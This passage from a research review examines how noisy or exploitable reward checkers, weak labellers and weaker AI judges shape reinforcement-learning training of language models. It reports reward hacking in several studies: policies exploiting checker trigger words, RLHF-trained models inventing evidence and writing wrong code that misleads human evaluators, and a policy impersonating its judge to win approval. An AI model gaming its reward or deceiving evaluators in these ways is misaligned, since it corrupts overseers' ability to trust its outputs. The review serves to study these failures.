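where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because training needs both right and wrong answers to compare. The other appears because a given push moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

Everything else on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, the policy moves towards always being right, and noise in the checker affects only how fast it learns. If J is zero, the policy's accuracy stays the same on average, and if J is negative, the policy moves towards always being wrong.

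This assumes that the policy sometimes gives the right answer to begin with. If $p$ is zero, it stays zero.

Random mistakes can slow training considerably. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, the 80/20 scorer gives 57% of the progress per step that a perfect scorer would. The difference grows late in training. With a perfect scorer, the remaining error rate after $t$ steps falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, but if the scorer randomly rejects some right answers, the error rate falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10.

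Noise can also change where the policy ends up if training includes a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J. For the ideal RLHF policy, random errors shrink the average score difference between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, so the odds of being right grow by a factor of $e^{J/\beta}$. With β at 0.2 and a policy that starts out right 30% of the time, a perfect scorer leads to 98% and the 80/20 scorer to 90%, and more training won't close that gap.

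To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that could solve about 13% of their Python problems, and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. After 1,410 training steps, it solved 20.8% of new problems with no flips, 18.6% with J at 0.7, 13.4% with J at 0 and 0.2% with J at −0.1. As predicted, the sign of J determined whether the model improved or got worse. The run with J at 0.7 was still behind the run with no flips when training ended, so it is unclear whether it would have caught up.

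The kind of mistake mattered too. With J at 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% when the checker's only mistakes were rejecting right answers, and 14.6% when its only mistakes were accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are especially dangerous, but their equation supports this only for a policy that is usually wrong. At 13% accuracy, it predicts more than twice as much progress per step with false rejections as with false acceptances. At 50% accuracy, it predicts equal progress with either, and above that, false rejections slow progress more.

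### How much random noise a policy tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. Each program's score was the share of three unit tests it passed, with a small penalty for bad formatting. With correct test results, training raised the average score on held-out problems from 0.487 to 0.890. They then reversed every test result for a random share of the groups, choosing again each time a problem came up.

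Reversing 20% of the groups reduced performance by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% reduced it by about two. The losses at 40% and above were substantial. These estimates are noisy because they come from only 90 problems. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The way GRPO computes advantages helps explain the tolerance. Reversing all the scores in a group turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens to a share $\varepsilon$ of the groups, the average advantage is $(1-2\varepsilon)A$. When 30% of the groups are reversed, the average shrinks to 40% of its original size but keeps its sign.

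Individual reversals did more damage than whole-group reversals. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results for individual answers, 0.854 when they reversed individual test results, and 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, compared with 0.900 for the clean baseline. Individual reversals scramble the ranking within a group, whereas a whole-group reversal preserves the ranking in reverse. Most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs, but they suggest that the damage from even random errors depends on more than their rate.

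The same experiments also used a more realistic source of error, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, half the policy's size, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. That looks like overoptimisation, and moderate rates of random reversals produced no similar pattern. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in both how often they were wrong and the pattern of their mistakes, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

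*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found even greater tolerance in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of checkers' mistakes, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions. It reached 75.9% without reversals. Because J was only 0.2, this result strongly supports the "rate, not fate" view.

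The equation for $p$ fails to predict what happened to Llama-3.1-8B in the same study. That model collapsed when the reversals affected 30% of questions, which leaves J at 0.4. The equation may miss this because it follows the average direction of training. Each real update also has a random part, since it uses a small group of answers, and this randomness might do lasting harm to a fragile policy before a weak signal can improve it. Nobody has shown that this happened to Llama.

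### When the answer key is wrong

Real checkers seldom make random mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that a program comparing answers with a key follows fixed rules, so randomly reversing its verdicts is a poor model of its mistakes. If the key is wrong, the program makes the same mistake every time.

They also found a flaw in some of the evidence for tolerance. Earlier researchers had trained models on a mathematics dataset whose labels were supposedly all wrong and got surprisingly good results. Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct. Trained on the remaining wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with correct labels. It scored about the same when it was rewarded only for putting its final answer in the requested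 format.

The wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so its answers easily matched them. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Even with 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. An algorithm designed to correct for noisy rewards didn't help at a 50% noise rate, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

Human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correcting. Across five models, training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points over training on the originals.

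A completely wrong answer key did less harm than Rad and colleagues' model predicts. Such a key rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative on every question, which in their model leads to collapse. Yet the trained policy beat the untrained model on new questions when each had a single attempt, though it did worse when both had several. A likely reason is that the wrong answer to one question is useless for the next, so the policy has no general bad habit to learn. This can't be the full explanation, because answer keys filled with random whole numbers left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training.

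The policy's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used the model's own common mistakes as wrong labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, but Llama models did worse once at least 50% were wrong. So did Qwen on graph puzzles, which its pretraining probably covered less. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. When Rahman and colleagues first trained a Llama base model on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning improved it even with 70% of labels wrong. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise reports that bad rewards harm models much less on tasks they are already good at.

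Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance of noisy rewards may come from having memorized the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. In another study, random rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A good result on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a Qwen model learned anything from noisy rewards.

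### Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted particular mistakes in an otherwise perfect checker to see what effect each one had. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each of two models solved after training.

| The checker's mistakes | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
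| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

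Random mistakes mostly slowed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with random rejections. Systematic rejections did little harm, because the policy could avoid the format the checker rejected and still give the right answer. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

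This doesn't always work. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can learn nothing from that subject. Mistaken rejections by real checkers can also lower final accuracy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, correcting them raised it from 51.8% to 54.5%.

False acceptances are much more damaging when they follow a pattern the policy can learn, because the policy can then earn full marks without giving a right answer. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. Nearly all answers then got the same score, so the reward could no longer favour exact answers over approximate ones, and accuracy plateaued.

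The two trigger words earned the same reward but affected the policy very differently. The polite word fitted naturally at the start of an ordinary solution, so the policy added it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly. When the policy used the programming word, it tended to write code-like text and then make up the output. Training reinforced this behaviour along with the word, and accuracy collapsed.

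### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. For every phrase $t$ they calculated a "conditional advantage",

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of the untrained model's answers that contain the phrase, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give answer $y$. If it is positive, answers with the phrase tend to be better than the others in their group. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

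| Answers containing the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage becomes more common along with good answers, and accuracy stops improving once nearly every answer contains it. If the conditional advantage is negative, a rare phrase tends to disappear because correct answers without it also earn full marks, but a common one can come to dominate first. The policy in the bottom row ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

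At the start, the checker in the bottom row accepted only about one wrong answer in eight and rejected no right answers, so its J was close to 0.87. It still ruined the policy, while a policy trained with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random (J = 0.5) lost 6 points.

J is misleading here because it is an average over the policy's current answers, and training changes those answers. In the mixture described earlier, where some wrong answers always pass and a random fifth of right ones fail, J starts at 0.6. After one round of selection, the only wrong answers left are those that always pass, so J falls to −0.2 even though the scorer's rules have not changed. Rad and colleagues' equation allows for this in principle, because it gives the direction of learning at each moment and the two rates may drift, but their experiments kept the rates fixed.

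Removing some of a checker's mistakes can make the trained policy worse. When Egashira and colleagues stopped the checker from accepting near misses on one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies ended up less accurate. One likely reason is that the remaining mistakes all pushed the policies in the same direction, towards answers that were too high or too low.

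The same checker can also ruin one policy without harming another. The programming word ruined both base models, but an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word during training, so it learned almost as well as it would have with a perfect checker.

In another test, the programming word worked only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. This fits the rule that repeated selection favours whatever passes most often. Because right answers always passed, training could favour an unreliable trigger only temporarily.

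Using a perfect checker at some steps also helped. When it was used at every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was mostly just delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

### Reconciling the studies

An imperfect checker can be "good enough" or "destructive". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of outcome depends on the structure of the mistakes, and its severity depends on the error rate. Most of the favourable results come from random reversals, while the unfavourable ones come from wrong labels that match the model's own errors, or from acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger.

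The training set-up accounts for some of the other disagreements. In a study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time, with a KL penalty and without the usual limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. Because of the penalty, some of the remaining loss might have been permanent. Llama's collapse under random reversals is harder to attribute to the set-up, and it means a positive J doesn't guarantee success even when the mistakes are random.

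Outside the laboratory-style experiments, much depends on whether the policy happens to find a loophole. One set of incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and this effect didn't grow over 800 steps. The result was much worse with a language-model judge that overrated answers beginning with certain phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to one stock phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

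Gupta and Joshi point out that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and that most of the tasks were mathematical. They also left out reward models trained on human preferences, except where these helped explain checkers' mistakes. Still, a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, and some of its most likely faults, such as overrating long answers, involve features that a policy can easily reproduce. The experiments with learnable triggers are therefore probably a better guide to RLHF than those with random flips.

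## Policies compared with the labellers who trained them

A reward model learns some of its mistakes from its labellers, and even one that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The policy should therefore be compared with the labellers as well as with the reward model. In several well-known experiments, a policy reportedly beat its labellers, or other people, at the same task. Most of these policies won by doing something the labellers couldn't do, or by writing answers that people preferred to human-written ones. The best evidence that a model can be right more often than its labeller comes from later experiments in which the labeller was a smaller model.

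### A backflip that is hard to demonstrate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One task was to make a simulated robot do backflips. The researchers acted as the raters, watching pairs of clips lasting a second or two and picking the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. To demonstrate a backflip, the raters would have had to control the joints of a body quite unlike a human one.

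This is a clear case of a policy doing something its labellers could judge but not do themselves. It is weaker evidence about policies trained on fixed labels, because the raters kept comparing new clips as the robot improved. Agents did poorly in tests where all the comparisons came from the start of training. In the video game Pong, for example, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

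Christiano and colleagues also tested their method on games whose score they hid from the agent. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that learned from people's comparisons scored higher than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. The game rewards overtaking, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance, while the raters tended to favour any progress towards it. An agent can therefore learn more from imperfect labels than from the true reward, although this result doesn't compare the agent's play with the raters' own.

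### Win rates against human writing

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and labellers compared the results with summaries written by the people who had posted them. The labellers preferred the summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters won about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length, which lowered its score by around 5 points.

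This comparison was between the policy's summaries and those Reddit users wrote of their own posts. These users were not the labellers and had no particular reason to write well. Labellers gave full marks to 23% of the users' summaries and 45% of the larger policy's. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a comparable amount of high-quality human writing, so it is unclear how well a model trained to imitate better writers would have done.

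*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-3 with stronger opponents on answering questions with a web browser. Contractors researched questions and wrote answers with references, and GPT-3 learned to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. A reward model was trained on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. The best system used best-of-n, generating 64 answers to each question and choosing the one the reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

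The demonstrators and labellers came from the same pool of contractors, so this result is close to a policy beating its own labellers. But the winning policy used best-of-64 sampling without reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning alone. Combining the two methods offered little further benefit.

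Judging also wasn't much quicker than writing. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average, and comparing two answers took about 10.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of language models, argues more broadly that a model trained only on human-written examples can't write better than the most skilled annotators. People can still usefully compare answers that are better than any they could write, it argues, just as people who can't paint can appreciate and criticise art. It attributes models' superior writing to RLHF.

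*Llama 2* gives little evidence for its claim that models surpass their annotators. It cites two outside studies for the claim. Its own chart shows reward model scores rising over successive versions, but this could happen even if the answers were no better than the annotators'. It also reports that the model's safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's, but the developers noticed this early, when the model was learning from written examples. That suggests imitation can also sometimes beat the average annotator.

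### Where the extra quality comes from

A policy can beat the average labeller just by avoiding bad answers. Suppose it imitates its labellers perfectly, and training then removes the worst fraction $f$ of its answers. If the judge makes no mistakes, a remaining answer beats a random labeller's answer with probability

$$\frac{1+f}{2}.$$

Removing the worst 12% of the labellers' answers gives a win rate of 56%, the same as WebGPT's, and removing the worst 30% gives 65%. A policy can therefore reach win rates of this size without producing any answer that a labeller couldn't have written. This fits the account in *Llama 2*, where the reward model quickly learns to give low scores to the poor answers that annotators sometimes write.

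Choosing among many samples can improve answers much more. With a perfect judge, the best of 64 answers would beat a fresh answer from the same model 98% of the time. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers won only 68% of the time, presumably because the reward model made mistakes and labellers were inconsistent. If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly, WebGPT's results would imply that the imitation model alone beat the demonstrators about 37% of the time, and that selection raised its answers from somewhat worse than the demonstrators' to slightly better.

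Pooling the judgements of many people is another source of quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeller agreed with the researchers on 72% of pairs, while the majority choice of three labellers agreed with them on 77%. These figures roughly fit a simple model in which every pair has a right answer, a labeller picks it 82% of the time, a researcher picks it 84% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In this model, a labeller and a researcher agree 72% of the time, while the majority of three labellers is right 91% of the time and agrees with a researcher 78% of the time.

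A reward model can pool judgements without asking several people about the same pair, because it fits one rule to thousands of similar pairs. Labellers' random mistakes then partly average out. But the reward models in this experiment didn't clearly beat a single person. On summaries of news articles, which it hadn't trained on, the largest model tested agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. It was also more biased than people towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%.

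Pooling can't correct mistakes that everyone makes, and agreement rates can't reveal them.

Nakano and colleagues note that GPT-3 had already learned much of what their task required, such as reading comprehension, from its original training on text. A labeller who knows little about a subject could therefore train a policy to answer questions about it well, as long as the labeller tends to favour answers that use knowledge from that earlier training.

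### Judges who share the labellers' blind spots

The main weakness of these win rates is that the evaluators were much like the labellers. If labellers tend to trust a confident tone, the reward model will learn to reward it and the policy will learn to use it. Evaluators with the same tendency will then report that the answers have improved.

Nakano and colleagues found that labellers struggled to spot subtle false statements. They asked labellers only to check whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference, not to research the facts. They acknowledge that this encourages a policy to pick references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly.

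WebGPT was also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Both scores were higher than GPT-3's but lower than people's. The questions were unlike most of those in training, so the result doesn't contradict the 56% win rate, but it does show that a model can beat people in a preference test without being as truthful as they are.

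Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. A policy either chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, or wrote a program. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, could run the programs, and usually earned more for correct verdicts.

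In all three set-ups, evaluators approved more answers after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The table gives percentages before and after training, and the rise in approval in percentage points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
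|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on verdicts for this task | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the top row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, though they tried at least as hard after training as before. On reading questions they used the full three minutes both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

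The trained policies were better at making wrong answers look right. On reading questions, they invented more convincing evidence and no longer switched positions halfway through an argument. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

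A control run suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the policy became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

The time limits make this a harsh test. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read properly in three minutes. For programming, the reward was a simulation of how people check code, because there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model. The results may not carry over to careful experts, but they mean that rising approval can't establish that a policy has become more accurate, at least when evaluators can't check the answers thoroughly.

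The summarisation result is probably more reliable, because a labeller can read a short Reddit post and compare it with a one- or two-sentence summary. Even there, the researchers saw overoptimisation when they optimised a policy too strongly against an earlier reward model. Labellers liked its summaries less, and the reward model's predictions eventually became negatively correlated with their preferences. The labellers noticed this decline, whereas people much like them in Wen and Zhong's experiment couldn't tell that the answers hadn't improved.

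### Labels from a weaker model

Replacing the human labeller with a small model makes it possible to study weak labels on tasks with known answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They also trained the stronger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

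$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak labeller's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak labeller's accuracy}}.$$

Suppose the weak labeller is right 60% of the time and the stronger model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. If the stronger model reaches 70% when trained on the weak labeller's labels, it has recovered half the gap, whereas if it copied the labeller exactly it would recover none.

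Models trained on a weaker model's labels almost always outperform the weaker model. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. Performance was scored against the benchmarks' own answers rather than by judges like the labeller. This is good evidence that a model can be right more often than the labeller whose fixed labels trained it.

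But the result was much weaker for the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred. On this task, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, 10% would mean an improvement from 60% to 62%. Burns and colleagues conclude that basic RLHF will probably work poorly for models much more capable than their supervisors. They measured only how accurate the reward model was and didn't use it to train a policy.

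They explain the gains by the knowledge the strong model already had. Weak labels, even if some are wrong, may be enough to point it towards a distinction it can already draw. Further training on text without preference labels gave their best results for reward modelling, perhaps by making the relevant distinctions easier to find. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies the process mathematically for reward models, using a small neural network that draws on prior knowledge when it queries a weaker one. It also notes that, in the original experiments, retraining the whole strong model worked better than keeping its internal representations fixed, so the strong model may need to do more than use what it already knows.

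Students lose some of these gains when they copy their labeller's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student trained to match its labeller would reproduce every mistake. In practice, students of much weaker labellers often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

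Burns and colleagues reduced copying by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest labeller and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method didn't work everywhere, and it presumably wouldn't help a student that is confidently wrong.

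These results may not apply to people supervising more capable models, for two reasons. The strong models had already been trained on a great deal of text written by people who could do the tasks, and no such text may exist for tasks beyond human ability. They had also probably learned much less about how a small language model makes mistakes than a future model would learn about how people do, so a future model could find it easier to copy a human labeller's mistakes.

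### Confident labels and unfamiliar comparisons

A more recent result seems to favour weak labellers over people. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained models with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of a set of human comparisons. They then used these small models to label the remaining pairs, and trained larger models directly on those labels. The larger models did better when trained on only the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident than when trained on human labels for all the pairs.

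Their full method keeps every pair but gives it a weight that depends on the difference $\Delta$ between the annotator's scores for the two answers:

$$C = 2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A tie gets no weight, a difference of 1 gets 0.46, and a difference of 3 gets 0.91. With this weighting, human labels for 20% of the data were enough to beat standard training on all of it.

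The small annotator learned from human labels and may only have smoothed out some of the labellers' random mistakes, so its results don't show that it understands preferences better than people do. The comparison between its most confident labels and the full human set also changes both who labelled the pairs and which pairs the model trained on, so some of the benefit may come from leaving out close calls.

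The measure of success is also indirect. Afzali and colleagues counted how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above that of a model that had only imitated preferred answers. The annotator chose those preferred answers in one case and people chose them in the other, so the imitation models differed too. If each policy was compared with its own starting point, as the description suggests, a policy trained on weak labels could have been compared with a weaker model. The reported results also come from single runs. They are a good reason to try small annotators where human labels are expensive, but weak evidence that a policy can surpass human judgement.

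Reward models that learn from weak labels may also be less reliable on unfamiliar data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used models with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters to label comparisons from one dataset, then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on those labels. They tested both the labelling models and the reward models on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Reliability on unfamiliar data matters for RLHF because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the original comparisons.

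Students often lost their advantage on the new datasets. One that learned from Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from the same dataset, but by only 0.52 points on one of the other datasets. Another, which used the confidence method from Burns and colleagues, recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its own dataset but had a slightly negative result on Anthropic's. The percentage is so large because the teacher was already almost as accurate as a strong model trained on correct labels, and the formula divides by the small difference between them.

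Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels overwrites general knowledge with features of one dataset. They added a penalty for moving the student's internal representations away from the original model's. This raised one student's advantage on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points, but another student was still 2.61 points worse than its teacher. Some of the poor transfer may also occur because the people who labelled different datasets disagree about what makes an answer helpful.

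### When unreliable comparisons don't improve the policy

A policy trained on weak comparisons might not outperform its weak labeller, even if a reward model or classifier can. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the usual sequence of imitation followed by training on comparisons. A small model wrote the examples and made the comparisons together with a slightly different version of itself. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

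Larger models trained to imitate smaller ones became more accurate than the smaller models, though less accurate than they would have been with correct examples. Further training on preference comparisons helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the models worse. This second stage used DPO, which has no separate reward model.

On the mathematics task, Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons with ones that always favoured the better answer. DPO then improved the model, even though the model had first been trained on flawed examples. They attribute the earlier failure to overoptimisation. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the policy learned the comparisons' mistakes. A strong penalty prevented this but also kept the policy too close to its starting point to correct what it had learned from the flawed examples.

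The comparisons still contained useful information. In Ye and colleagues' method, the unreliable judge compares each written example with an answer from the trained model, which replaces the example if the judge prefers it. They then train a new model on the revised set. This method improved on imitation alone and beat DPO on all three kinds of task. It also beat DPO when people working under time limits supplied the examples and comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model.

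The same kind of feedback helped or failed to help depending on how it was used in training, so label quality alone didn't set the limit in these experiments. The failure might be partly specific to DPO, since Ye and colleagues didn't test training with a separate reward model. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, using a reward model improved policies that had already been trained directly on the same comparisons, which suggests that the choice of method could matter.

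## Policies trained against a judge weaker than themselves

The most direct test of the ceiling view is to train a policy with reinforcement learning against a weaker judge, on problems whose correct answers the researchers know but don't use in training. They can then check throughout training whether the policy still gets more answers right as its score rises. In one such experiment, the policy became clearly better at the problems than its judge, then got worse. In another, the policies improved almost not at all, even though most of their judges were larger than the policies.

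### A judge that solves two thirds of the problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, used competition mathematics problems, half for training and half for validation. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The judge saw the problem and the policy's written solution, but not the policy's private reasoning or the right answer. It judged the final answer eight separate times, and the reward was the share of those times it accepted the answer as correct.

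The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and peaked at 72.6%, after which its accuracy declined while its reward kept rising. Rewarding the same starting model for matching the right answers instead raised its accuracy to 77.3%. Since the policy started below 66.7%, training on the judge's verdicts must have produced at least 56% of the improvement that training on the true answers did.

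So a judge can train a policy to solve more problems than the judge can. The judge also had a harder job than a checker usually does, because flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. When it found a flaw in a solution, it still had to decide whether the final answer was right. The team didn't report how often the judge's verdicts were right, so we can't compare the policy's accuracy at solving problems with the judge's accuracy at grading solutions.

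During the decline, the policy learned to add commentary in which it posed as the judge or as another participant. About 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These tricks work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. That may explain why reward carried over from training problems to new ones better when it came from the judge than when it came from true answers. The difference was larger when the team used only a fifth of the training problems. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems.

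### Measuring the judge and finding the peak

To track the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{a\,(1-a)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that are right, and $a$ is the share the judge accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of about 0. The 80/20 scorer from earlier sections has an MCC of 0.59 if 60 of the 100 answers it judges are right.

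The team defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. They used MCC rather than accuracy because a judge that accepted everything would score well on accuracy whenever the policy was usually right.

This definition has its own flaw, because MCC can also fall when the policy improves. If 95 of the 100 answers are right, the 80/20 scorer's MCC is only 0.31, although its error rates haven't changed. But this effect would have been small in the experiment, because the same scorer's MCC falls only from 0.58 to 0.55 as a policy improves from 66% to 73%. The drop in accuracy and the policy's impersonations of the judge are also evidence of hacking, and neither depends on MCC.

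As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score did not show the peak, and the team could locate it only because they had the correct answers. A developer who had correct answers to all the training problems would train on those instead of the score.

One compromise is to have experts mark a sample of answers during training. With 1,000 marked answers and an accuracy near 73%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to find the best stopping point precisely. Marking 1,000 long research reports would also cost far more than marking 1,000 numerical answers.

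### Adding a critic

The team's remedy was debate, in which a critic argues against each solution before the judge votes. The same model plays both solver and critic, with different prompts. If a share $r$ of the votes accept the solution, the solver receives a reward of $r$ and the critic receives $1-r$. Training improves both roles at once. Afterwards, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic matters only for its effect on the solver.

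With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%. The improvement over the judge alone, as a share of the gap to training on true answers, was

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%.$$

Accuracy also stayed near its peak for many more steps, and the judge's MCC took much longer to fall. That stability is probably more useful than the extra two points, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

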